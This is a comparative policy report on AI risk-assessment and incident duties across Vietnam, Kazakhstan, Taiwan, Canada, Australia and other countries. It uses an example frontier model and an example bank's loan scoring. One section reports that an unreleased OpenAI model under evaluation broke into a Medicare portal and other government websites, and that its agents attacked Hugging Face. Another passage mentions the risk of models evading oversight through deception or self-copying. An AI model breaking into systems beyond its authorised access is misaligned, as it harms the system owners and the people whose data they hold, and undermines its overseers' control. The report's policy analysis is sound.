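The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers automated lending only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The system makes the final decision to approve or refuse credit.
- The bank acts on that decision without independent approval by a credit officer.
- The loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

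An employee at the example bank reviews every application, so the system probably isn't high-risk. If it also doesn't mislead anyone about the use of AI, it is low-risk. The bank would then have to account for the system only if officials saw signs that it was breaking the law or affecting someone's rights. The bank wouldn't need a risk-management plan, even though every year the system refuses 400 creditworthy people who have employment gaps. In the EU, scoring individuals for credit is a high-risk use even if an employee makes the final decision.

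Vietnam's binding rules contain roughly the same exemption for human review that Korean officials described at a press briefing in January 2026, but with a useful qualification. According to Dang and Le's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*, Decree 142 exempts systems with human review only if the review is substantive and independent and happens before the decision takes effect. A bank employee who sees the system's score and clicks "approve" within two minutes may not meet that standard. The bank could check by running the same hidden-score trial as in the Korean example.

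Decision 33 doesn't give an amount for the loan threshold. Until the State Bank sets one, a bank with fully automated lending can't finish classifying its system. Loan size is also only a rough measure of harm. If the threshold were 1 billion dong (about $39,000), a bank could automatically refuse every applicant for a small credit card without its system being classified as high-risk.

### The conformity assessment

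Suppose the bank stops reviewing applications and uses the system for loans above the threshold. Before launch, it would have to show that the system meets the law's requirements for high-risk AI. Nam Dương, in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, lists the minimum contents of the risk-management system. The provider has to:

- identify and assess risks to human rights, safety, security and the public interest
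- check that the data are accurate enough, suitable and representative
- make sure people can monitor the system and intervene
- take measures against the risks it has found
- review those measures after significant changes

The data check would be valuable for the example bank. About 10% of its creditworthy applicants have employment gaps. If such people make up only 2% of the old loan files the bank used for fine-tuning, the system has had few examples from which to learn which of them repay.

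According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), the provider classifies the system, prepares a technical file, carries out the assessment and publishes the results on a national AI portal. The provider then monitors the system and repeats the assessment after a significant change or an incident.

The bank can do the assessment itself, but some providers need a certificate from a registered outside body. They include providers of robots that treat patients without a professional confirming each adjustment, and of systems that stop benefit payments on suspicion of fraud. However, providers can do their own assessment of AI that keeps aircraft apart without needing an air traffic controller's approval, possibly because of existing aviation certification.

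Vietnam's law bars a system from use until it passes an assessment, which is a much firmer duty than Korea's duty to attempt an impact assessment. But a bank that assesses its own system also decides whether the system has passed, and the law sets no maximum error rate.

In May 2026, VCI Legal reported that the portal wasn't operating yet and that it was unclear which outside bodies were licensed to assess systems. Providers therefore had nowhere to publish their results, and those that needed outside certification could not carry out the duty at all.

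### Deadlines and penalties in Vietnam

A bank that was already using a listed system before 15 August 2026 has until 1 September 2027 to comply. A bank that started using one in the following six months has only until 1 March 2027, so banks that started two days apart can have deadlines that differ by six months. Officials can still suspend a system during the transition if it could cause serious harm.

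Vietnam's AI law provides for administrative and criminal penalties but leaves the size of administrative fines to the government. Decree 401, which covers the digital technology industry, sets a maximum fine of 200 million dong (about $7,830) for organisations, according to VietnamPlus' *Fines of up to 200 million VND for violations*. That is about a third of the Korean maximum. VietnamPlus gives the decree's effective date as 22 November 2026, but Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December.

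Decree 401 probably doesn't penalise a company for skipping a conformity assessment. VietnamPlus lists violations such as obstructing research and submitting false applications for state support, but doesn't list failure to assess an AI system. The AI law also removed the AI chapter from the digital technology law. Officials can still order a provider to reclassify a system or suspend its use.

The rule on compensation could cost companies more than the fines. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The rule doesn't cover damage that the victim caused intentionally or that resulted from an emergency or an event beyond anyone's control. If 400 wrongly refused applicants each had to pay 20 million dong more for a loan elsewhere, together they could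 claim 8 billion dong, or 40 times the maximum fine in Decree 401.

They would still have to prove their losses. This rule covers only high-risk systems, so the bank could avoid it by keeping a credit officer who properly reviews each decision. That would be a good result if the officer caught the mistakes.

### The example model in Vietnam

Vietnam considered following the EU on general-purpose models. An October 2025 draft, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), included a definition based on the high-impact capabilities of such models. The final law omits that definition and mentions general-purpose models only as something the state wants to develop and fund.

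Decree 142 confirms that the classification rules apply to systems, and to models only when they are part of a particular system. Korea has left this question open. The developer of the example model therefore doesn't have to classify it, whatever its training compute. If the developer offers a chatbot in Vietnam, it is the provider of a system that is probably medium-risk. It would have to notify the ministry of the classification, tell users that they are talking to an AI and add machine-readable marks to any images, audio or video. It wouldn't have to test whether the chatbot helps people break into computers.

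After a serious incident, the developer would have to fix, suspend or recall the system. As the system's provider, it would also have to report the incident within 72 hours, compared with 24 hours in Korea's draft notice.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as copied from the EU's AI Act. The law's distinction between providers and deployers supports this, as does its conformity assessment. Asia News Network's *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* reports that the high-risk rules drew on both the EU and Korea. The Korean influence is harder to see, because Korea requires no conformity assessment and Vietnam didn't adopt Korea's separate duties for very large models.

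### Risk and autonomy in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”*. South Korea's law, which Park calls the first horizontal AI law to come fully into force, took effect four days later.

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also has three risk levels, and the owner of a system chooses its level. But the levels depend on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. Losing a minimal-risk system would have little effect on its users. Losing a medium-risk system would make its users less efficient or cause them some damage, and losing a high-risk system could cause an emergency or seriously harm the economy, security or people's lives.

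This works well for a power grid but badly for lending. If the example bank's system stopped for a day, employees could process the applications themselves, so the system is probably medium-risk. But it harms the people it wrongly refuses while it is running normally. An official might interpret "disruption" to include wrong results, though that isn't the obvious meaning.

The law also classifies systems by autonomy. Autonomy is low if a person always makes the final choice, medium if a person can correct the system's decisions, and high if nobody can. The example bank's system formally has low autonomy. Even without an employee making the final choice, it would have only medium autonomy, since the bank could reverse a refusal. The law leaves the special rules for highly autonomous systems to other legislation.

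### Duties of owners in Kazakhstan

Every owner has to manage risks throughout a system's life, whatever its risk level. The owner must:

- identify and analyse known and predicted risks when people use the system as intended
- assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse
- take measures to prevent or remove the risks
- update this work at least once a year

Kazakhstan's wording closely follows the EU's AI Act, but the EU imposes these steps only on high-risk systems. Its version covers far more companies, including a shop with a simple chatbot. The example bank would have to assess its scoring system even though it probably isn't high-risk. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses AI.

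Of the duties in the three laws, the duty to assess foreseeable misuse is the closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Someone will predictably ask a chatbot built on the example model for help with a cyberattack, so its owner should assess that risk. But the law that imposes this duty doesn't require any particular test or a report to the state. The duty applies to systems, so it is unclear whether a developer that sells only access to a model has to do anything. The law also has no clause on foreign companies.

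Owners must also keep the documents specified in a list that the authority responsible for AI has to approve. The law requires outside audits only for owners who want their systems on a government list of "trusted" high-risk systems.

### Prohibited systems in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan bans systems that can manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit their vulnerabilities or identify their emotions without consent. It also bans systems that classify people by biometric data to discriminate against them, process personal data illegally, or create and distribute illegal content. An owner that finds a risk of any of these things must act immediately and may have to switch the system off.

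The Kazakh ban depends on what a system can do, whereas Vietnam mostly bans particular purposes. A general-purpose chatbot can usually guess a writer's emotions, so the Kazakh ban, read literally, could make the chatbot illegal unless every writer consents. Regulators probably won't read the ban so strictly, but the text gives developers little certainty.

Kazakhstan's law also bans systems that assess people over time based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. The EU's ban on social scoring has similar wording but applies only if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated context. Kazakhstan's ban has no such limit, so it could cover the example bank's credit scoring. The law allows exceptions under other laws, and the bank should make sure that one covers its scoring.

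Kazakhstan's AI law leaves penalties to other legislation. On the same day, the country adopted a companion law, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025). Claims for damage follow the ordinary civil code, with no special rule for deployers like Vietnam's.

### Taiwan's instructions to ministries

Taiwan's legislature passed its Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the Act took effect on 14 January 2026. It works quite differently from Korea's AI Basic Act. Taiwan's Act sets out principles such as transparency and fairness, and tells the government how to turn them into rules.

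Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has to develop an AI risk classification framework compatible with international ones. Ministries responsible for sectors such as health and finance can then write their own rules. The Act contains no list of high-risk uses and no fines. A company needs both the framework and a rule for its sector before it can carry out a duty to classify its system. Aguinaldo Ribeiro's plan for Brazil would similarly leave companies waiting for regulators.

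Taiwan's Act doesn't require the developer of the example model to evaluate it. The example bank would look to the non-binding guidelines on AI that the financial regulator published in June 2024, before the Act existed. They advise financial firms to consider how independently a system makes decisions and what remedies customers have. A bank that followed this advice would have good reason to examine its wrongful refusals and to let applicants challenge them.

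## Why Canada and Australia dropped their binding duties

In May 2024 Canada and Australia both looked likely to adopt binding AI duties. Canada had a bill before parliament, Australia's government was preparing mandatory rules, and ministers from both countries signed a statement on severe AI risks at a summit in Seoul. By the end of 2025 both countries had dropped their plans. Australia's government changed its mind again in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

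### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). It describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to set thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. Governments left that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, without shared thresholds.

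The ministers used only the words "recognised", "planned" and "intended" in the agreement. None committed to passing a law, so Canada and Australia didn't break the agreement by not passing one.

The companies promised more under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 developers agreed to withhold any model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits they set themselves. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and to publish a safety framework before the French summit.

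*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and found a median of only 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still score only 54%. Many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

The commitments also help some countries more than others. Under them, a company should share with trusted bodies, including the government where it is headquartered, details it can't publish. Two of the 16 companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are based in South Korea, and one, Cohere, is based in Canada. Australia has none, so it had little claim to information when something went wrong there.

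### The Canadian bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, in a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have required the person responsible for a high-impact system to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law*. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The Logic reported that industry and civil society found it too vague.

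In November 2023 Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a set of amendments. The annexes from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) list seven classes of high-impact use: employment, services to individuals, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing.

The second class would have settled several questions that remain open in Korea. It covered decisions on whether to provide a service to someone and what to charge, which would have included lending and insurance pricing. The system only had to be used "in matters relating to" the decision, so a score that an employee reviews would have counted. The duties fell on whoever managed the system's operations, which would have included the example bank. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of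 Bill C-27* (2023) shows that the bill also counted economic loss to an individual as harm. The bank would therefore have had to assess its wrongful refusals.

The amendments added duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one for the first time, the developer would have had to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take measures against it and test whether they worked. A qualified third party would then have checked that the developer had complied. Korea's Article 32 requires no outside check. Canada also had no compute threshold. It defined a system as general-purpose if its developer designed it for many fields and purposes. That definition would have covered both the example model and a chatbot trained with a millionth of its compute.

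The bill's duties began only when a system reached the market or went into use, a gap that later became important. According to the minister's annex, developers wouldn't have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, so a laboratory could have given an unreleased agent access to the internet without assessing it.

The maximum fine for breaching these duties was the greater of C$10 million and 3% of worldwide revenue. C$10 million is roughly 300 times the Korean maximum.

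The bill reached committee in April 2023, according to Fasken (2023). That September the opposition stopped a hearing after the first witness's opening remarks, because members didn't want to hear evidence on a text that was about to change (Tech Newsday, *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills*, 2023). The full amendments took two more months, and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) was still sending comments on them the following March. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and parliament was prorogued, which ended both the session and the bill.

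The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. In June, Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he wouldn't simply bring the old bill back. In a later exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, after a minister had said that legislation governing AI exists, the MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas asked for its title and said he knew of no such act.

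In Canada today, the example developer can release its model without an AI-specific risk assessment. The bank has somewhat more to do because the federal banking supervisor's guideline on model risk, which covers AI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. As in Singapore, the guideline is a supervisor's expectation rather than a statute.

### The questionnaire for federal bodies

Canadian federal departments do have a binding duty. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires them to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. They must also publish the results.

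The assessment is a scored questionnaire. Some questions add points for risk, such as when the people affected are vulnerable or a decision is hard to reverse. Others give credit for safeguards such as consultation and checks for bias. The department's risk points, as a share of the maximum, determine the system's level.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Must a person make the final decision? |
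|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, and easily reversed | No |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and probably reversible | No |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | Yes |

If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. Suppose a department uses the example model to screen applications for farm grants and gets 110 of 200 risk points, or 55%. That puts the system at level III. With enough safeguards, the score falls to 93.5 points, or about 47%, and the system drops to level II. The department can then let the system reject applications without an official making the final decision.

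This rule is much clearer than Korea's "significant impact" standard, and a department can work out the answer in an afternoon. But officials fill in the form about their own project, and they get the deduction for having safeguards, whether or not the system's error rate has fallen. A department just above 50% has a reason to answer in its own favor. Publishing the answers helps, because a journalist or a rejected farmer can at least read them.

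Unlike the test Korean officials described in January 2026, the Canadian rule doesn't exempt a department from the assessment when a person makes the final decision.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's government published its proposal for mandatory guardrails on 5 September 2024. Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have had to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
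2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality of their data
4. test models and systems, and monitor them in use
5. make meaningful human oversight possible
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions and AI-generated content
7. let affected people challenge a decision
8. share information with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance
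10. carry out a conformity assessment

AI could be classed as high-risk in two ways. A use could qualify because of its foreseeable effects on people's rights, health, safety or legal position. The example bank's loan scoring would probably have qualified this way. General-purpose models would have qualified automatically, because the government reasoned that nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. It proposed no compute threshold, so this second group would have been very large.

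A Senate committee supported that approach in its final report later that year. According to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*, the committee wanted an AI law that explicitly classed general-purpose models as high-risk, and it complained that the big technology companies had avoided its questions.

The Australian government never drafted a law to impose its proposed guardrails, and hadn't decided whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI act. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had found gaps in existing law. In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government dropped them in favour of existing laws, sector regulators and a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding. The institute could test models and advise regulators,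 but it couldn't require developers to hand over their models.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being evaluated got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read statistics that weren't public. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and saw no personal health records.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. It emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister earlier that month and not mentioned the breach. The company says he didn't know about it.

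OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that reporting was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. A short deadline for a bare first report, like the 24 hours in Korea's draft notice, would address this kind of delay. But somebody also has to act on the report, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found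 evidence of delays in Canberra too.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that his government would legislate after all. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not published a bill, start date, fine or threshold. It defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which may or may not include the example model.

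The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Agencies will consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Parliament's AI committee went into more detail in its final report later in November, though none of its recommendations are law yet. It wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). It also recommends that regulators shouldn't be able to penalise a company using information the company was required to report. This should make companies more candid, and regulators could still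 investigate independently.

The proposed duty on security controls would cover an unreleased model, unlike Canada's bill. The ten guardrails Australia proposed in 2024 might have covered one through testing, but none of their headings mentioned reporting an incident to the government, so Australia might still have waited 84 days for the email even if it had adopted them on time.

### Explaining the turn away from binding rules

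**Elections and parliamentary time** explain how the Canadian bill died, but not why the government didn't revive it. The bill had spent 30 months in parliament when prorogation ended it. The Liberals kept power, and in June 2025 they reintroduced a cyber-security bill that had died the same way. In Australia, the election result should have made the guardrails easier to pass, because Labor won a larger majority in May 2025, but the government dropped them seven months later. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them, lost his cabinet post after the election, which may have mattered more than the result. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president, so a legislature can find the time if the parties agree on a text.

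There was less agreement in Canada, where doubts about the draft slowed the bill considerably. Champagne said that people asked above all for more clarity. Critics also objected to giving enforcement to the minister who promotes the industry, and he responded by moving investigations to a commissioner. But these were reasons to amend the bill rather than drop it, and his amendments had already fixed much of it. Korea passed its Act even though it left the compute threshold to a decree and gave enforcement to the ministry that promotes AI. Vagueness may even have helped the Act pass, since companies couldn't yet see what they were opposing.

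**American pressure**, a popular explanation, fits the dates badly in Canada, where the bill died two weeks before Donald Trump took office. Pressure could still have discouraged a new bill. In June 2025 Canada gave up a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it, so the government traded digital policy for market access at least once. In August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and Australia dropped its guardrails that December. The timing alone doesn't show that the threat caused the decision, and the Productivity Commission had given the government a domestic reason for it. Korea let its Act take effect despite similar threats, and Australia has since announced duties that would fall almost entirely on American companies.

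**Competition for investment** is probably the best-supported of these explanations for Australia. The Productivity Commission's reason was economic growth, and the government wants American developers to invest in the country, where OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to be the main customers of large planned data centres. But it isn't clear that the guardrails were keeping investors away. Amazon announced A$20 billion of spending on Australian data centres in June 2025, while the guardrails were still government policy. In 2023, Champagne had used the same argument in favour of regulation, warning that uncertainty about the rules would make Canada unattractive to investors. The desire for investment can apparently lead a government to support or oppose regulation, so it doesn't explain much on its own.

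The last explanation, that foreign developers are difficult to regulate, doesn't account for why both governments also dropped the proposed duties on banks, employers and hospitals, which are easy to reach. In November 2026 Australia revived only the part that is hard to enforce. Nearly all the companies that train frontier models are outside both countries, and Altman declined to appear at the Sydney hearing. Korea faced the same difficulty and dealt with some of it by requiring large foreign companies to appoint a representative.

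Canada probably lost its bill mainly through delay, and then had a government with other priorities. Australia probably made a deliberate choice to favour growth, at a time when the danger from frontier models seemed remote. Even in July 2026, when Albanese presented a national AI framework, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) listed the framework's concerns as copyright, education, the workforce and energy. Four months later he announced a safety regulator. In an August survey, before Australians heard about the Medicare breach, 44% called AI a risk and 17% an opportunity, so the breach probably gave ministers a reason to act on a worry that voters already had.

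Unlike Canada and Australia, South Korea kept its binding duties, and it may have done so because it had made them easy to accept. Its Act combines support for the industry with a very small maximum fine, and MSIT added a grace period. Canada's bill would have imposed substantial costs from the start.

### Was it a retreat?

No company in Canada or Australia ever had to assess a model under these proposals, so "retreat" wrongly suggests that companies were released from existing duties. Canada had a bill that hadn't left committee, and Australia had a consultation paper. The one Canadian duty that was in force, which applies to federal departments, remains in force. The British government's unpublished frontier AI bill is similar, except that ministers haven't formally given it up.

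"Dropped" is fairer as a description of policy. In Canada, Champagne told parliament in 2023 that it was "pivotal" to pass the act immediately, and that delay would leave AI unregulated for many more years. His party then stayed in office but stopped trying to pass it. Australia's ministers had listed the duties one by one, so companies had good reason to start preparing for them.

Australia's retreat from binding duties may have lasted less than a year for frontier developers, but it continues for the example bank. The November announcement doesn't cover loan scoring, and the bank's only new duty comes from a privacy law amendment that takes effect on 10 December 2026. The bank will have to state in its privacy policy that it uses personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, including decisions where an employee acts on the computer's score. It still won't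 have to find out how many creditworthy applicants with employment gaps it refuses.

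## How far the national duties agree

The table covers ten countries as of early December 2026. It uses the same example model and example bank for each country, so any difference in duties comes from the rules.

| Country | Case | Trigger | Assessment required | Recipient | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Model | 10^26 FLOP, most advanced technology and risk of serious effects | Identify, assess and mitigate risks | MSIT | Order, then up to 30 million won | In force; fines mostly deferred |
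| South Korea | Bank | Loan assessment that can seriously affect rights | Risk-management plan; attempt at an impact assessment | Bank's files; main points of the plan public | As above for the plan; none for the impact assessment | In force; unclear if it covers the bank |
| Japan | Both | Developing, providing or using AI | None, but must cooperate with the government | Government, if it asks | None | In force; penalties proposed for the most capable AI |
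| Singapore | Model | None | None | None | None | Voluntary testing |
| Singapore | Bank | Any use of AI by a financial institution | Risk assessment of each use | Bank's files, open to MAS | Closer supervision | Guidelines; deadlines in 2027 and 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Model | None | None | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary testing |
| United Kingdom | Bank | Automated profiling for serious decisions | Data protection impact assessment | Bank's files; regulator if a high risk remains | Up to £8.7 million or 2% of turnover | In force |
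| Brazil | Model | Potentially significant effects on rights | Preliminary assessment and documented tests | Developer's files; regulators on request | Up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover | Bill |
| Brazil | Bank | High-risk use, which may not include credit scoring | Algorithmic impact assessment | Regulators; conclusions probably public | As above | Bill |
| Vietnam | Model | None for a model on its own | None | None | None | Law covers systems only |
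| Vietnam | Bank | Large loans decided without proper human review | Conformity assessment | Science ministry and national portal | Suspension; compensation to victims | In force; deadlines in 2027 |
| Kazakhstan | Both | Owning an AI system; unclear for a model on its own | Risk assessment, updated yearly | Owner's files | Set by other laws | In force |
| Taiwan | Both | None yet | None | None | None | Act in force; ministries still have to write rules |
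| Canada | Model | None | None | None | None | Bill dropped |
| Canada | Bank | Use of models by a federally supervised bank | Management of model risk | Banking supervisor | Closer supervision | Guideline from May 2027 |
| Australia | Model | "Frontier" AI, not yet defined in detail | Manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation | New regulator | "Significant penalties" | Announced |
| Australia | Bank | Automated decisions with significant effects | None, only a notice in the privacy policy | Public | Under privacy law | From 10 December 2026 |

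Only South Korea clearly has a binding duty in force to assess a model like the example model, and its officials said in January that no model met the conditions. The bank has more duties, but they often come from laws that aren't about AI. Britain, Singapore and Canada have no general AI statute, but the bank must do more under their privacy or banking rules than under the AI statutes of Japan and Taiwan.

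Review by an employee may exempt the bank's system from the main duties in Korea and Vietnam, but not in Singapore.

National rules have so far converged most in vocabulary and least in legal force. Their triggers and methods of assessment fall in between.

### Vocabulary

Governments describe their aims for AI in similar words. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national AI strategies. Of these, 71 support AI research and 68 support ethical use of AI, but they differ much more on human rights, public participation and inclusion. The shared aims are weak evidence of shared duties, since a strategy can endorse ethical AI without requiring anyone to do anything.

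Similar legal terms can differ in meaning between countries. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a study of a tool for predicting diabetes, treats Korea's "high-impact" category as equivalent to the EU's "high-risk" one. The two categories list roughly the same fields, but the EU's includes credit scoring even when an employee makes the final decision. In Vietnam, "high-risk" means that a system is on the prime minister's list, while in Kazakhstan it depends on what would happen if the system broke down.

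*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of convergence. It splits 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills into individual provisions and records where a full search found nothing. The sample includes the EU and eight of the ten countries in the table, but not Vietnam or Kazakhstan.

Researchers found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class. Of these, 27 define "generative AI" and only 8 use the term "general-purpose AI". The choice of term affects which systems are covered, because definitions of generative AI usually depend on what a system produces. A small image generator would fit such a definition, but a very capable model that only sorts loan applications might not.

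### Triggers

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, although the developer can try to rebut this. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea uses the same threshold but also requires a model to meet its conditions on technology and effects. The example model exceeds all of these compute thresholds.

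Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, but frontier training compute grows that much in about 20 months, based on the doubling time of about six months given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which would match Korea's. A developer would still have to check Korea's other conditions.

Most countries don't use a numerical threshold. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself. Of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition, 15 rely on a written description, the kind of content a system produces, or both. Negotiators could agree on a common threshold fairly easily, but aligning 15 definitions that courts and officials may each interpret differently would be harder.

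### Methods of assessment

Countries largely agree that companies should test their own AI. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 of which provide for self-assessment. Only 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment, and some of these also allow self-assessment.

The documents agree much less on what a test should measure. Most provisions on safety testing name the kind of test but don't specify a benchmark or what result would count as failure. Only two documents in the sample, the EU's code of practice and a British description of the AI Security Institute's methods, mention human uplift testing, which compares what people can do with and without a model's help. This is probably the most direct way to find out whether a model makes an attack easier.

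*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly concludes that countries agree duties should be proportionate to harm, but that no major framework defines an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms. The developer of the example model therefore can't look up whether 8 successful break-ins a year are acceptable, and the bank can't look up whether 160 wrongful refusals are.

### Legal force

In the sample compiled by Schwab and colleagues, 85 of 382 provisions (22%) are binding and in force. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil has 18, while ten of the 20 jurisdictions have none. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force".

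Brazil's total is a reason to be cautious about these counts. Brazil's AI bill isn't law, and the country's 18 binding provisions come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, which do little to make a private bank assess its loan scoring.

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about Korea. They say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but later cite Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. The summary is probably right, because Article 30 is about state support for verification and certification, and Article 32 prescribes no particular test.

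The study is a working paper. AI models proposed much of its coding, which the researchers then checked, and they relied on translation for Korean texts. The authors acknowledge that drawing the categories from EU, OECD and G7 documents favours the EU. The data end on 30 July 2026, before MAS issued its guidelines and Australia announced its new duties.

The legal form of a duty also doesn't fully predict what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Financial regulators have similar influence over the firms they supervise.

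Comparing fines alone can give a misleading picture of enforcement, because a regulator may also be able to stop a service. *The Law of Stop* (2026) interprets Article 40 of the Korean Act as letting MSIT order a company to stop providing high-impact AI until the required measures are in place. By contrast, of the 11 jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has given that body power to act on its findings.

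### Does the EU set the standard?

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because other governments copy them or companies apply them everywhere. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* also counts the direct reach of EU law over foreign companies, as one of four Brussels effects. Direct reach is weaker evidence of a world standard, because a Korean company that obeys EU law to sell in Europe may not follow it anywhere else.

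Vietnam's conformity assessment and Kazakhstan's steps for managing risk suggest some copying. Schwab and colleagues found that other countries had adopted the EU's category for high-risk uses much more than its separate category for general-purpose models. Chile's government proposed a bill modelled closely on the EU's text, but companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it, and it has stalled.

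The think tank CEPA singled out Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's model. Canada's bill has since died, and Brazil's is still pending. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* points out that Korea and Japan avoided some of the EU's stricter requirements, although people sometimes describe their laws as EU-influenced. It says there isn't enough evidence yet for a firm answer on whether the Act will shape regulation worldwide.

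In a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 firms, only about 3% both cited the EU's AI Act and had their headquarters outside the EU, which is limited evidence of a Brussels effect. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the study's best-known figure, that 47% of the firms citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. But only 13% of the firms studied had any AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. That is about 205 firms, of which about 96 are outside the EU.

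Hajdari also writes that these foreign firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act. This can't be true of all of them because, as the same article explains, the Act covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. A company can also cite a law without doing what it requires. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% of the companies in its study carry out no AI impact assessments.

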